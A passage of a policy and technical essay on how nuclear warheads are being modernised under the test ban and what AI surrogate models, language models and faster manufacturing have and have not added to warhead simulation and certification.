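The navy presents the W93 as the first American warhead and reentry programme "initiated in nearly four decades", according to Seapower's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026). The government also numbers its development phases as it does for a new warhead. Changes to an existing warhead go through phases whose numbers begin with six, so the W87-1 is in Phase 6.3, whereas the W93 was due to enter Phase 3 in October 2026. Its budget would rise from $807 million in 2026 to $1.1 billion in 2027 and, on present plans, $1.5 billion in 2031. Production should start in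 the mid-2030s.

NNSA has said from the beginning that it can certify the W93 without a nuclear explosion, but its explanation has varied. When the programme became public in February 2020, Charles Verdon, NNSA's head of weapons programmes, said the design derived from a device that the United States had already tested in Nevada, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 07*. Physics Today's *Take your pick* (2020) reported that the nuclear package would come from an existing weapon. NNSA (2023) said more loosely that all the "key nuclear components" would follow "currently deployed and/or previously tested nuclear designs". The Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is designing the nuclear package, likewise describes previously tested components with modern materials and manufacturing.

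These statements have different meanings. Verdon's suggests that something close to the whole device has exploded before. The later ones refer to the components, and could be true even if the laboratories never tested all of them together. They could also be true of designs that the United States tested but never deployed. This doesn't mean that the W93 lies outside the test record, and Los Alamos may only have been simplifying for a general audience. But "previously tested" can mean several things, and how much the ban restrains this warhead depends on which meaning applies.

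NNSA also has reasons to describe the W93 differently to different people. Officials emphasise what is new when they address the navy and Congress, which are paying for something modern. They emphasise past explosive tests when they address supporters of the test ban, who want to hear that nothing fundamental has changed. Both descriptions can be true, since the reentry body and many other parts are new while the nuclear design is based on previously tested designs.

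### France and Britain

France prepared for the ban by resuming nuclear tests in the Pacific under President Jacques Chirac in September 1995. The series ended in January 1996 after six of the eight planned explosions. One aim was to complete work on the TN 75, a submarine warhead that then entered service. Another was to settle on a nuclear charge that France could use in later warheads without testing again. The atomic energy commission, which designs French weapons, called this charge "robust".

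The warheads now in service grew out of that work. An airborne warhead, the TNA, entered service with the air force in 2009, and a submarine warhead, the TNO, followed in 2016. France put an updated version, the TNO-2, into service with a new missile in October 2025. The commission has presented the TNA as the first warhead in the world with its performance guaranteed by simulation.

The French warheads come closest, of all those in service, to the kind of design that the ban should have prevented. France never exploded the TNA or the TNO in its finished form, and it openly credits simulation for their certification. However, the simulations depended on data from tests that brought France heavy diplomatic criticism in 1995, and the designers stayed close to the charge they had tested. The French programme shows that simulation can help turn a tested design into a new warhead. It provides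 little evidence about designs without a tested predecessor, and no state can now repeat France's method without breaking the moratorium.

Britain is developing a new warhead, the A21 or Astraea, which ministers describe as a British design and the first British warhead developed without a live test. It should enter service in the 2030s, replacing a warhead that has been in service since 1994. The government told Parliament in February 2020 that it would develop the replacement, and in 2025 ministers promised £15 billion for the warhead programme. Britain carried out its last test in Nevada in November 1991.

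Britain is developing its new warhead alongside the American W93, in what the Department of Energy calls "parallel design, development, and production". Both warheads will use the same American reentry body, and a 1958 agreement allows the two countries to exchange information about weapon design. Britain has set off only 45 nuclear explosions, many of them in Nevada, so some of the confidence in its new warhead may come from American tests. Ministers have not said which tested design the warhead is based on. It is still years from certification, so for now it shows only that Britain believes it can build one without explosive tests.

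### Inside the test record

In none of these cases has a state certified a design that lacks a test record. Congress ended the Reliable Replacement Warhead before NNSA had certified it. The W76-2 and the B61-13 are adaptations of tested weapons, and the French warheads are based on a charge from the 1995–96 test series. The W87-1, the W93 and the A21 remain in development. States have still modernised their arsenals steadily under the ban, which has produced new military options and may soon produce a warhead that its owner officially counts as new.

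The seven cases are weaker evidence than they appear, because nearly all the information about them comes from the agencies that build the weapons. Outsiders cannot check how closely a warhead resembles the tested design it is based on. Russia and China have also renewed their arsenals, but they disclose too little about the warheads to compare them with these cases. The United States also accuses both countries of secret low-yield tests, so whether their warheads are untested is disputed.

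Staying within the test record is also a choice rather than a physical necessity. Governments do it partly out of caution and partly to save time. The Department of Energy says the tight schedule for another warhead, the W80-5 for a sea-launched cruise missile, "dictates a design selection that highly leverages fielded weapon designs".

The record of more than a thousand test explosions also includes many designs that never entered the stockpile. The 2027 request includes funding to restudy test data on such designs, in support of decisions about modernisation and "responsiveness to emerging threats". Better use of those data would widen the range of warheads that NNSA could truthfully describe as based on earlier tests. This would weaken the ban's restraint even if nobody certified an untested design, and better simulation would help more with this than with any sharp departure from past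 designs.

The next projects may not fit this pattern as easily. Williams told Congress that NNSA was designing "novel and advanced capabilities", and that a team formed in 2025 aimed to demonstrate new systems within two years and have them ready to field two years later. A defence bill drafted in Congress in June 2026 would authorise up to two new or modified nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

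In November 2026 Senate appropriators added $77 million for a bomb called the B94, the first new bomb designation in decades. Trevithick (2026), in *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades*, thinks it is probably a weapon for deeply buried targets, on which work began by 2022. The laboratories might build it from parts of existing weapons, as they did the B61-13, or attempt a design that differs more from those already tested. An NNSA spokesperson told Trevithick's publication earlier in the year that more information about the buried-target weapon would appear "when it is strategically beneficial to the United States".

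## What has AI added to warhead simulation, on the public record?

American officials have announced a good deal about AI and nuclear weapons since 2023, mostly about speed, which can mean faster simulation or faster design and manufacture of parts. The test ban relies on uncertainty about whether a design that has never been exploded would work. Laboratories would remove that uncertainty by becoming more confident in such designs. Faster calculation and manufacture would leave it in place, though they could still bring new warheads into service sooner.

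The announcements also cover two different kinds of software. Surrogate models imitate simulations, while language models, such as those made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, read documents, write code and can run other programs for a scientist.

### How a surrogate model works

Suppose engineers want to find the shape of aircraft wing that creates the least drag for a given lift. They have a simulation that divides the air around the wing into millions of small cells and calculates the flow through each one. It takes a day to simulate a single shape, so they cannot try many. They run it on a few hundred shapes that cover the range they care about, and train a machine-learning model on the results. During training, a computer adjusts the model until its predictions of lift and drag come close to the simulated ones. The trained model can then make predictions for a new shape in a fraction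 of a second, because it does not calculate the flow. The engineers can try a million shapes, pick the best ten and put those through the full simulation.

The surrogate model has learned only from simulations, so it inherits their errors. If the simulation is wrong about the angle at which the wing stalls and loses its lift, the surrogate will repeat the mistake. The two will agree closely, and only a wind tunnel or a flight will show that both are wrong. The surrogate also adds its own error, which engineers can measure by comparing it with simulation runs kept out of the training. That check is easy and useful, but validation requires comparing the surrogate with a real wing.

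Surrogates are least reliable outside the range of their training data. One trained on slender wings will still produce a figure for a thick, stubby wing, and the engineer cannot tell from the figure alone that it is a guess. Engineers can partly fix this by building known physical laws into the model so that it cannot give physically impossible answers, or by correcting it with real measurements where they have enough.

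Somebody still has to run the slow simulation to produce a surrogate's training examples. A surrogate is therefore worth training when designers have many similar questions to answer, and a laboratory with a very fast computer can make better surrogates than one without.

### Faster calculation

The weapons laboratories were working on AI for warhead simulation before chatbots became famous. In 2019, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory formed a project called Vidya to combine several of its machine-learning efforts, make the design process more efficient and support decisions about the stockpile.

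The fullest public account of the plans came four years later from NNSA's simulation programme, in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (2023). Writing on behalf of the three weapons laboratories and NNSA headquarters, Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues reported that surrogate models had been up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation, "with only limited degradation in accuracy". At that rate, a month-long calculation would take about three-quarters of an hour. They expected this to let weapons designers explore options that had previously needed too much computing time.

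The figure of a thousand is the best case, and the strategy does not specify which problems surrogates achieved it on or how much accuracy was lost. A surrogate for how one part heats up is much easier to build than one for a whole weapon. The public cannot tell which kind the figure refers to, or whether it comes from weapons work.

Ahrens and colleagues were more open about the difficulties. Training a sufficiently accurate model of a complex problem typically takes tens of thousands to millions of examples, but the United States has relatively few full-scale experiments and a limited number of underground tests. Simulations would have to supply much of the remaining data, and a surrogate model trained on them can reproduce their errors. They therefore call for research into models that obey physical laws and can learn from sparse data.

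On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership to install OpenAI's latest reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), Microsoft would help to deploy them, and researchers at Livermore and Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, would also have access. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* quoted the partnership's stated focus as "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide". The laboratory's examples of what the work could achieve were mostly civilian, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. None was warhead design, although the announcement said that Venado would move to a classified network.

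The move had happened by 28 August 2025, when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. The laboratory listed plutonium ageing and safeguards against biological threats among the uses. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting head, said the agency used AI to analyse diagnostic data, optimise experiments and improve the running of its facilities. These uses can save scientists' time, but they can be grouped with faster calculation only loosely, because a language model does not itself work out how a material behaves. It can help someone write the program that does, or read the results.

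In Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a report from a visit in January 2026, Gary Grider, the laboratory's head of high-performance computing, said he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". He also described giving a simulated weapon a chosen fault and then simulating its explosion in a thousand different ways.

Laboratories were running such simulations long before they had the chatbot. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons at Los Alamos, told the same reporter that the laboratory was doing calculations he "could only dream of doing" in the 1980s. Most of that difference comes from forty years of improvements in computers and codes.

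The clearest evidence on how much AI has added so far comes from Brad Wallin, who runs Livermore's weapons programme. In a 2026 interview in SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*, he said that the El Capitan supercomputer was about twenty times faster than its predecessor and was already having a big impact on design and assessment. But the laboratory had not bought the machine for AI, and he described AI techniques as "something we're just jumping into now". Wallin had good reason to praise the new methods, so his modest description is believable. As of 2026, Livermore's designers seem to have gained more speed from ordinary computing than from AI.

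### Faster engineering and manufacture

Claims about how soon a weapon could enter service mostly concern engineering and manufacturing. The boldest is on the Department of Energy's undated web page *AI*, which says that using AI in manufacturing and certification might "drastically reduce the time to field" a new weapon. The page also describes surrogate models as "dramatically speeding up" simulations and covers a weapon's whole life, from the discovery of materials to inspection in service.

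That sentence is hedged twice, since the department is only "exploring" these uses and the reduction only "may be possible". Using AI to certify whole warheads faster would bear directly on the test ban, but the 2023 strategy suggests that "certification" has a narrower meaning here. Ahrens and colleagues discuss certification together with manufacturing, and their example is software that screens parts for defects, much as AI helps doctors read medical scans. A laboratory can certify that a part has no cracks without learning anything new about whether an untested warhead would explode as predicted.

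David Beck made a similar claim to the Senate when he was President Trump's nominee to run NNSA's weapons programmes. He now holds that post, according to the Department of Energy's official biography, *Dave Beck*. He wrote in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for David Beck* that AI could help NNSA stay ahead of American adversaries in designing and making nuclear weapons, and would increasingly become "an indispensable tool". He mentioned materials discovery, design optimisation and advanced manufacturing.

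The Washington Times (2025), which dates Beck's testimony to 7 October of that year, presented these answers as a disclosure that NNSA was using AI to maintain and modernise every current warhead. On AI, Beck wrote only that he understood NNSA to be using it already "to execute its missions". Asked how NNSA's work compared with that of adversaries, he replied that he was "not privy" to what the agency might be doing. His answers are good evidence of what the incoming leadership wanted, but not of what the laboratories had achieved.

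Seven weeks later, on 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission to pursue this ambition, as reported in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The Department of Energy leads the programme, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and data. Vox put its cost at $320 million. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project.

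The weapons programme is a full member of Genesis, though most of what Genesis covers is unrelated to weapons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* lists ten projects that the laboratory will lead in the first phase, on subjects including fusion energy, biology and the Earth's climate and oceans, and nineteen more to which it will contribute. Williams wrote in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (14 September 2026) that NNSA would use the platform to improve warhead designs, discover new materials and accelerate production. Wallin likewise described using AI to speed up the back-and-forth between part designers and production sites.

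"Improve warhead designs" is broad enough to include making a part cheaper or easier to build. The emphasis on production is more specific. It makes sense for a country that, as Wallin explained, invested in scientific tools during the decades of stockpile stewardship but much less in production, because it did not need to produce much.

### Aires Tide

The first product of Genesis was Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle about 11 feet (3.4 metres) long. It carries sensors to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would encounter on the way to its target. Engineers use such measurements to make sure that a weapon's parts survive. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*, for example, describes a rocket flight that supplied vibration data for the nonnuclear components of the W93 submarine warhead.

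NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide on 24 June and said it was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the three weapons laboratories and NNSA's Kansas City plant designed, built and tested several vehicles from scratch in five months, between October 2025 and March 2026. This work would normally take about two years.

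Those two figures give a ratio of roughly five, so NNSA must have counted something different to get seven, perhaps only the manufacturing. Neither announcement gives the dollar cost of Aires Tide or of the conventional vehicle it was compared with. The saving may well be large, but the exact multiples are publicity figures.

Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team connected an AI model to its existing simulation tools. If an engineer wanted, for example, a structure that held an instrument in a certain place without letting it overheat, the AI model ran the simulations, compared the results and offered several options. Turner estimated that engineers had previously spent 99 per cent of their time setting up such work.

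In this case, AI sped up the use of simulations by doing the tedious part. It also helped arrange the sensors and power supply inside the vehicle. El Capitan modelled heat and vibration, and Livermore contributed simulation expertise.

AI was not the only reason for the savings. The team 3D-printed the vehicle's body in less than a week, and Sandia credits that method with significant reductions in time and cost. No published figure separates AI's contribution from that of 3D printing. Turner also said that a main difficulty was getting laboratories in different places to share their design files, which faster models would not have solved.

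In May 2026 the team dropped two vehicles from a balloon at about 32,000 feet (10 kilometres) over an army range in Utah. Both were smaller than the full-size version, and the one Sandia describes, released on 19 May, was half scale. Engineers recovered one of the two vehicles. The drops showed that the vehicles flew stably and that the sensors worked, but a fall from that height cannot reproduce the speed and heat of a warhead returning from space.

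Aires Tide shows that a small team can use AI and 3D printing to get from an idea to a flying prototype in months. The same method could plausibly shorten work on casings, mounts, cables and the many other nonnuclear parts that account for much of the time a warhead takes to build.

Aires Tide gives almost no evidence about nuclear explosives. It was a concept demonstrator that Sandia never meant for production, and the physics of its flight is the ordinary engineering of heat, stress and airflow. The team could also build the finished system, test it and compare the measurements with the predictions, which no warhead designer can do under the test ban. If a model gives a poor answer, the team loses a prototype and a few weeks. NNSA intends to use the flight data to improve later systems.

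Officials nevertheless present the vehicle as a sign of how weapons may be developed. Sandia describes a possible future in which engineers create new weapons systems "at far less time and expense". Williams argues that the vehicle's real significance is the method behind it, which he places in a plan to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already approved, quickly enough to influence what adversaries decide. He thinks that being able to field tailored nuclear weapons at short notice would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with novel weapons of their own. But he concedes in the same article that warhead development takes years and that no single solution is likely to change this.

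If Williams's plan succeeds, it will weaken the treaty's intended limit on improving nuclear weapons, without any advance in nuclear physics. A government that could adapt tested designs to new jobs in two or three years instead of ten would improve its arsenal faster without going beyond what its past tests cover, as the United States did with the B61-13 bomb. Better manufacturing would produce this effect even if AI contributed nothing to simulation.

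### Greater confidence in an untested design

None of these announcements includes a claim that AI has made a laboratory more confident in an untested warhead, though a few statements come close.

Ahrens and colleagues expect AI to help reduce design margins "prior to experimental data being available". A margin is the allowance engineers leave for what they do not know, so reducing it before the measurements arrive means trusting the model. But they are writing about environmental specifications, the conditions a weapon must withstand, which a vehicle like Aires Tide can measure.

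Beck promised to acquire computing power for advanced physics models and AI that would "more accurately represent nuclear phenomena" and so help to evaluate the performance of American weapons. He also wrote that the laboratories' science and computing tools "enable the development of the future stockpile" without explosive tests. This claim covers new warheads as well as old ones, and goes beyond what the National Academy of Sciences panel would accept in 2002. But he was describing stewardship as a whole, and he presented what AI might add as a hope. He based his assurance that current warheads are sound on the annual assessments since 1992. At the hearing he told senators that there was no technical need to resume testing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rosen grills NNSA defense programs nominee on nuclear weapons testing* (2025).

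Vox reported that data from more than a thousand American tests now serve as training data for AI that can help ensure the existing arsenal works. It is unclear from the report whether the laboratory trained surrogate models on those data, gave the OpenAI model access to them, or did both. A language model that can search old test reports saves scientists time, whereas a surrogate trained on test measurements makes predictions about weapons.

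The 2023 strategy is more cautious than any of the later statements. Ahrens and colleagues wrote that NNSA must be able to judge whether an AI model's answer is credible and sometimes to explain how the model reached it. Until researchers solve those problems, they wrote, the laboratories should limit AI in high-consequence decisions to validated solutions or keep a human in the loop. Taken strictly, the limit to validated solutions rules out relying on a surrogate for a warhead outside the test record. Keeping a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard, since the person has no independent measurement to check the model's answer against. No later announcement reports that the laboratories have lifted either condition. Livermore still stresses "trust, validation and responsible use", and NNSA describes keeping human judgement at the centre in its account of Aires Tide.

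Officials who boast about a flight vehicle would probably have found some way to mention a gain in confidence if they had one. Their silence is only weak evidence that there was no gain, though, because such a result would be among a laboratory's most sensitive information.

### What remains secret

The United States publishes more about its weapons programme than most nuclear-armed states, but the facts needed to determine what AI has added to its warhead simulations are classified. The government has not said which parts of a warhead calculation use surrogate models, how large their errors are, or whether it has used any AI result in an annual assessment or a certification.

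The work on Venado is just as closed. Officials would not let Vox's reporter question the model. Williams says the software behind Aires Tide is a leading commercial model whose "guardrails", the limits on what it will help with, are specially configured for national security work on computers cut off from the internet. He does not say how these limits differ from those in the public version. He presents the arrangement as reassuring because the model's answers stay within the government, but this also means nobody outside can judge how useful the answers are.

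It is unclear how much of the test record the new systems can access. Grider showed the Vox reporter a library of magnetic tapes and said that "the world's nuclear information is right in there". The laboratory keeps this data off any accessible network because it is so sensitive. NNSA is still digitising other old test records, so models trained today may have learned from only part of the record.

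Outside groups have asked for more openness. Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that follows Livermore, argues that the laboratory's part in Genesis "deserves close public attention" because Livermore combines classified data, experimental facilities and computing power. Livermore, Los Alamos and the Department of Energy's headquarters did not respond when Scientific American asked about the programme.

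## Does AI reduce the uncertainty that explosive tests used to settle?

The laboratories keep their error figures secret, but outsiders can work out which uncertainties AI can reduce. Similar uncertainties arise wherever engineers must rely on predictions about things they cannot test first, and civilian scientists publish many of their results.

An explosive test dealt with two sources of doubt at once. Designers might have calculated too few cases and missed a combination of circumstances in which the warhead would fail. More computing reduces this sampling error. The simulation might also misrepresent the physics, which would make every case wrong in the same way, however many they ran. Nobody can tell how large this simulation error is without measurements.

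### A bridge and its margin

Suppose engineers are designing a bridge that can carry 1,000 tonnes, and they use a simulation to predict the load from a severe storm. Gusts can arrive in countless patterns and each run covers one, so the engineers run 100 patterns and average the loads. The average is 800 tonnes, which leaves a margin of 200. The design is safe as long as the prediction is wrong by less than that.

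The 100 results typically differ from their average by about 200 tonnes. The estimated sampling error in the average is this spread divided by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 200 ÷ √100, or 20 tonnes. The engineers then train a surrogate model on the 100 slow runs and use it to cover 10,000 patterns in an afternoon. The sampling error falls to 200 ÷ √10,000, or 2 tonnes, but the surrogate does not match the slow simulation perfectly, which adds an error of, say, 5 tonnes.

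The engineers have also compared the simulation with loads measured on existing bridges of the same type, and found it wrong by up to 250 tonnes. The simulation treats the deck as rigid, while real decks sway. Simulating 10,000 storms instead of 100 gives a very precise average for a rigid deck, but doesn't reduce the error from ignoring sway. When the engineers fit sensors to an existing bridge, record how it sways and correct the simulation, the error falls to 60 tonnes.

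| Error in tonnes | 100 slow runs | 10,000 surrogate runs | Surrogate runs plus new measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Surrogate's own error | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Simulation error | 250 | 250 | 60 |
| Total | 270 | 257 | 67 |
| Margin | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A cautious engineer adds the errors together in case they all act in the same direction. The surrogate model cut the sampling error by 90%, but the total error still exceeded the margin until someone took new measurements.

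Computing would have mattered more if the engineers had started with very few runs. Four runs would have left a sampling error of 100 tonnes. Adding a simulation error of 150 tonnes would have brought the total to 250, which is more than the margin. Extra runs alone could have reduced that total to little more than 150. How much a surrogate helps therefore depends on which error was larger at the start.

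In warhead certification, the laboratories similarly weigh their uncertainties against the margins to failure, according to *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025). Miller, the former Livermore director who said that tests alone never certified a weapon, reports that the laboratories' supercomputers have become about ten million times more capable in thirty years. Yet he says it remains "beyond the state of the art" to describe the whole test record with a single approach to simulation. This suggests that too little computing was not the main problem.

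Simulation error has nevertheless fallen a good deal without explosive tests. Designers in the testing era had to adjust their codes to match individual tests, sometimes differently for tests within one family of designs. Miller says today's codes can match broad categories of warhead at once, often without significant changes. He also describes a puzzle from the 1960s, when Livermore's calculations of past explosions seemed to violate the conservation of energy. Scientists solved it after testing ended, through new theory, better simulation and checks against experiments. So measurements made without an explosion can settle some doubts that remained in 1992, though they cannot show how a complete new warhead behaves.

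### Predictions outside the training data

Models that learn from data can also fail on events stronger than those they were trained on. Weather forecasters can study this weakness because they find out every day whether they were right. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of an AI weather model on decades of past weather, but removed all the strong hurricanes, categories 3 to 5, from one copy's training data. That copy was as good as the others at forecasting ordinary global weather, but it could not accurately forecast real category 5 storms.

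Its good record on ordinary weather did not indicate that it would fail. The researchers also trained copies of the model on data that left out strong storms from only one ocean region. These copies had some success with category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The model could generalize from one region to another, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

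*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes another example, from medicine. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Doctors could discover the errors because patients fell ill whether or not the tool had raised an alarm, but weapons laboratories can't check predictions this way for a warhead that is never exploded.

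Unlike the developers of a weather model, a laboratory building a warhead surrogate can make more training data whenever it has computer time. If designers become interested in an unfamiliar design, they can run the slow simulation on many versions of it and train the surrogate on the results. The surrogate will then match the simulation closely, even for a design far from anything measured. But under the test ban, the laboratory cannot add to its record of nuclear tests.

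### Modified and novel designs

A simulation usually makes similar errors about similar things. If it underestimates the load on an existing bridge by a tenth, it will probably do much the same for a slightly longer version, and engineers can correct for that. They cannot assume that the same correction works for a new type of bridge. They found the original error by measuring real bridges, so they do not know how large the error is for a type that has not been built.

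Miller ranks warheads in much the same way. He says the programmes so far have produced weapons no newer "than a refurbished 1980's Chevrolet". The laboratories are only now beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones but stay within what he calls a well-tested "design space", with similar size, weight and yield. These designs are more uncertain than an ageing warhead but less uncertain than a completely untested concept.

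Miller considers stewardship valid as long as changes are well grounded in past test data and leave enough margin. Even in the testing era, better simulation reduced the number of tests a new concept needed only if past data reasonably represented the design. Miller wrote the paper to defend stewardship against calls for a return to testing, so he had reason to describe generously what it can do, but he sets much the same limit as the National Research Council's panel did in 2012.

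No published method measures how far a design lies from the test record, and the distance can be hard to judge. A warhead whose parts all come from different tested designs could still behave in a way that none of those designs did. AI makes this judgement harder to check, because a laboratory with a model that fits many old tests at once can present a new combination of parts as falling within the range of those tests. That may be correct, but the model's good fit to the old tests does not prove it.

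### The ignition forecast

The best public example of AI predicting a difficult nuclear experiment comes from the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's laser complex. On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules of energy to a fuel capsule, which released 3.15 megajoules through fusion. This was the laboratory's first ignition, defined here as getting more energy out than the laser put in.

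Livermore's scientists had combined simulations with machine learning to forecast the result. According to the laboratory, they showed its leaders the forecast a few days beforehand. The forecast gave a 50.2 per cent chance of ignition, compared with 17.3 per cent for the design that had set the previous record of 1.35 megajoules in August 2021. The predicted yield was two to three times that record, and the actual yield was 2.3 times.

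The scientific paper, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), came out in *Science* nearly three years later and put the probability of ignition at more than 70 per cent. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gave it as 74 per cent. The laboratory's article and the paper both present their figures as forecasts made before the shot. Their figures could differ because they come from two versions of the model or two ways of counting, but the difference matters for judging the forecast's accuracy.

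A single success cannot show which figure was better. If one forecaster gives a 74 per cent chance of success and another gives 50, a success favours the first by 74 to 50, or about one and a half to one, which is weak evidence. On a rough calculation, it would take about twenty comparable shots to tell the two apart reliably. The facility makes only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, as Gizmodo reported, and the design often changes between them.

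The yield forecast is more impressive than the yes-or-no forecast because it could have been wrong in many ways. It also concerned a result that no laboratory had produced before, so the model extrapolated somewhat beyond its past data. But the engineering change was modest. The team had modified an earlier design and raised the laser energy by about 8 per cent, and it could correct the model with data from years of shots on the same machine.

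Kelli Humbird, a physicist on the team that developed the model, said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model" and hoped to make predictions for the next several experiments. Brian Spears, who led the work, said the methods "still have much to prove". The laboratory made a stronger claim, writing that ignition lends credence to using the same methods in stockpile stewardship.

That is fair for the many parts of stewardship that laboratories can check against experiments. The fusion team learned within hours whether its forecast was right, and could then improve the model and try again. A forecast for an untested warhead would rest on the same kind of reasoning, but with no explosive test to check it. Success with fusion capsules makes such a forecast somewhat more believable, but does not show how large the forecast's error would be.

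### How AI could reduce simulation error

AI can also reduce simulation error indirectly, by helping scientists learn more from the measurements they are allowed to make. The strongest argument for this is that AI can help them choose experiments, which matters a great deal when a facility can manage only a couple of dozen attempts a year. Humbird told Gizmodo that the team wants to use its model this way. In the laboratory's account of ignition, Jim Brase, a computing manager at Livermore, said that researchers use the model to design the next experiment, feed the result back into the model and repeat.

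Los Alamos has similar plans. Dickman (2025) writes in *What and Why*, an article in the laboratory's magazine, that weapon simulations "hinge on data" from experiments at specialised facilities. AI can help scientists design targeted experiments and analyse the results faster. Subcritical experiments are even rarer than laser shots, so one extra experiment aimed at the least certain part of a simulation could reduce uncertainty more than any number of additional calculations.

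In the bridge example, engineers could use a surrogate trained on the rigid-deck simulation to find which gusts matter most, but not to discover that they should measure the sway, because the simulation contains no sway. Similarly, AI can rank the uncertainties that scientists have already put into their codes. It can reveal a missing effect only when measurements disagree with the prediction, and scientists still have to work out what the effect is.

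AI could also help scientists learn more from the old tests. Experts have long had to interpret the record of more than a thousand explosions a few at a time, and they could use a model to look for patterns across all of them. University of Rochester researchers, who work on laser fusion, attribute the gap between simulation and experiment to complex physics and limited measurements. They report that statistical models helped fill it, both at their own laser and at Livermore.

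In drug design, Brase said, such models can use data on similar molecules to predict how a new one will bind after only a few measurements. This is the most hopeful precedent for novel warheads, since it concerns things nobody has made before. But the method still needs a few measurements of the new molecule, and the test ban allows no comparable measurements of a complete warhead of a new design.

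The old data are also less informative than their quantity suggests. Miller explains that tests yielded overall results but rarely the details that would explain why a weapon behaved as it did, so designers had to infer those details from simulations. Several explanations may therefore fit the same result, and a flexible model could match every old test for the wrong reasons. Scientists can guard against this by checking the model against tests kept out of its training data. This is a serious check, but those tests come from the same record as the rest, so it resembles the internal validation in which the sepsis tool had done well.

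AI may help most with errors in the codes themselves, because scientists can find many of them without any nuclear measurement. A programming mistake can make a code solve its equations wrongly, whether or not those equations are accurate. Programmers look for such mistakes by running problems with known answers or by comparing two independently written codes. AI systems are good at reading and rewriting code, and Los Alamos says AI is modernising the computer languages it uses. If this work removes old mistakes, it will make predictions about untested designs more reliable, though it will not show whether the equations are right.

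Prager and Córdova Carrizales contend that the United States already learns more about nuclear explosions from stockpile stewardship than it did from detonations. Their evidence is that scientists now study in detail the explosives and other materials whose effects they once only observed. Miller agrees that some laboratory experiments provide data that a nuclear test could not. But these experiments measure parts of a weapon separately, so they leave the most doubt about a design whose parts have never operated together.

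### Where AI can check its own answers

AI has advanced fastest on tasks where a computer or an experiment can quickly confirm the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. They also announce a research organisation that will study, among other things, whether AI can automate AI research. In their first experiments, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

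The evaluation group METR reached a similar finding in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the length of the tasks AI could complete had been doubling every four months, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. The gains were greatest in coding and mathematics, where developers can train models by checking solutions automatically. METR also had models design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers found none of them useful.

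That result bears on the hope that AI will choose better experiments. AI is good at picking the most informative option from a defined set, which is largely a calculation. Working out what nobody has thought to measure is closer to the open-ended task on which METR's models failed. These models may improve quickly, so this is a weaker objection than the absence of measurements, which would limit even a perfect reasoner.

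Much of the work of building a warhead can be checked without a nuclear explosion. Engineers can test a bracket, fly a vehicle like Aires Tide or run a code on a problem with a known answer, and AI should keep improving at all of these. The final question about a novel design is whether the complete nuclear device works as predicted, and the most direct way to check is an explosive test, which the treaty forbids.

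Kapoor and colleagues warn against stopping at this kind of conclusion. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether simulation and new rules could make drug testing faster. The weapons laboratories have been asking the equivalent question since the 1990s. They have replaced the forbidden test with many smaller checks, and the two new underground test beds in Nevada are meant to add more. If AI makes each check more informative, the gap left by the missing test will narrow for designs close to the old ones. The argument does not show that the gap will close for designs that differ sharply from them.

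Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of technology and security, gives a more basic reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He argues that machine learning "cannot generate new facts from nothing" and only reorganises what is already known, and that people can recognise its bad answers only by testing them against some "ground truth". This understates what reorganising can do, since scientists solved the energy puzzle partly by thinking harder about old explosions. But Lin is right that when two theories fit all the available data and disagree about a new design, no amount of analysis can show which is correct.

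### The experts' disagreement

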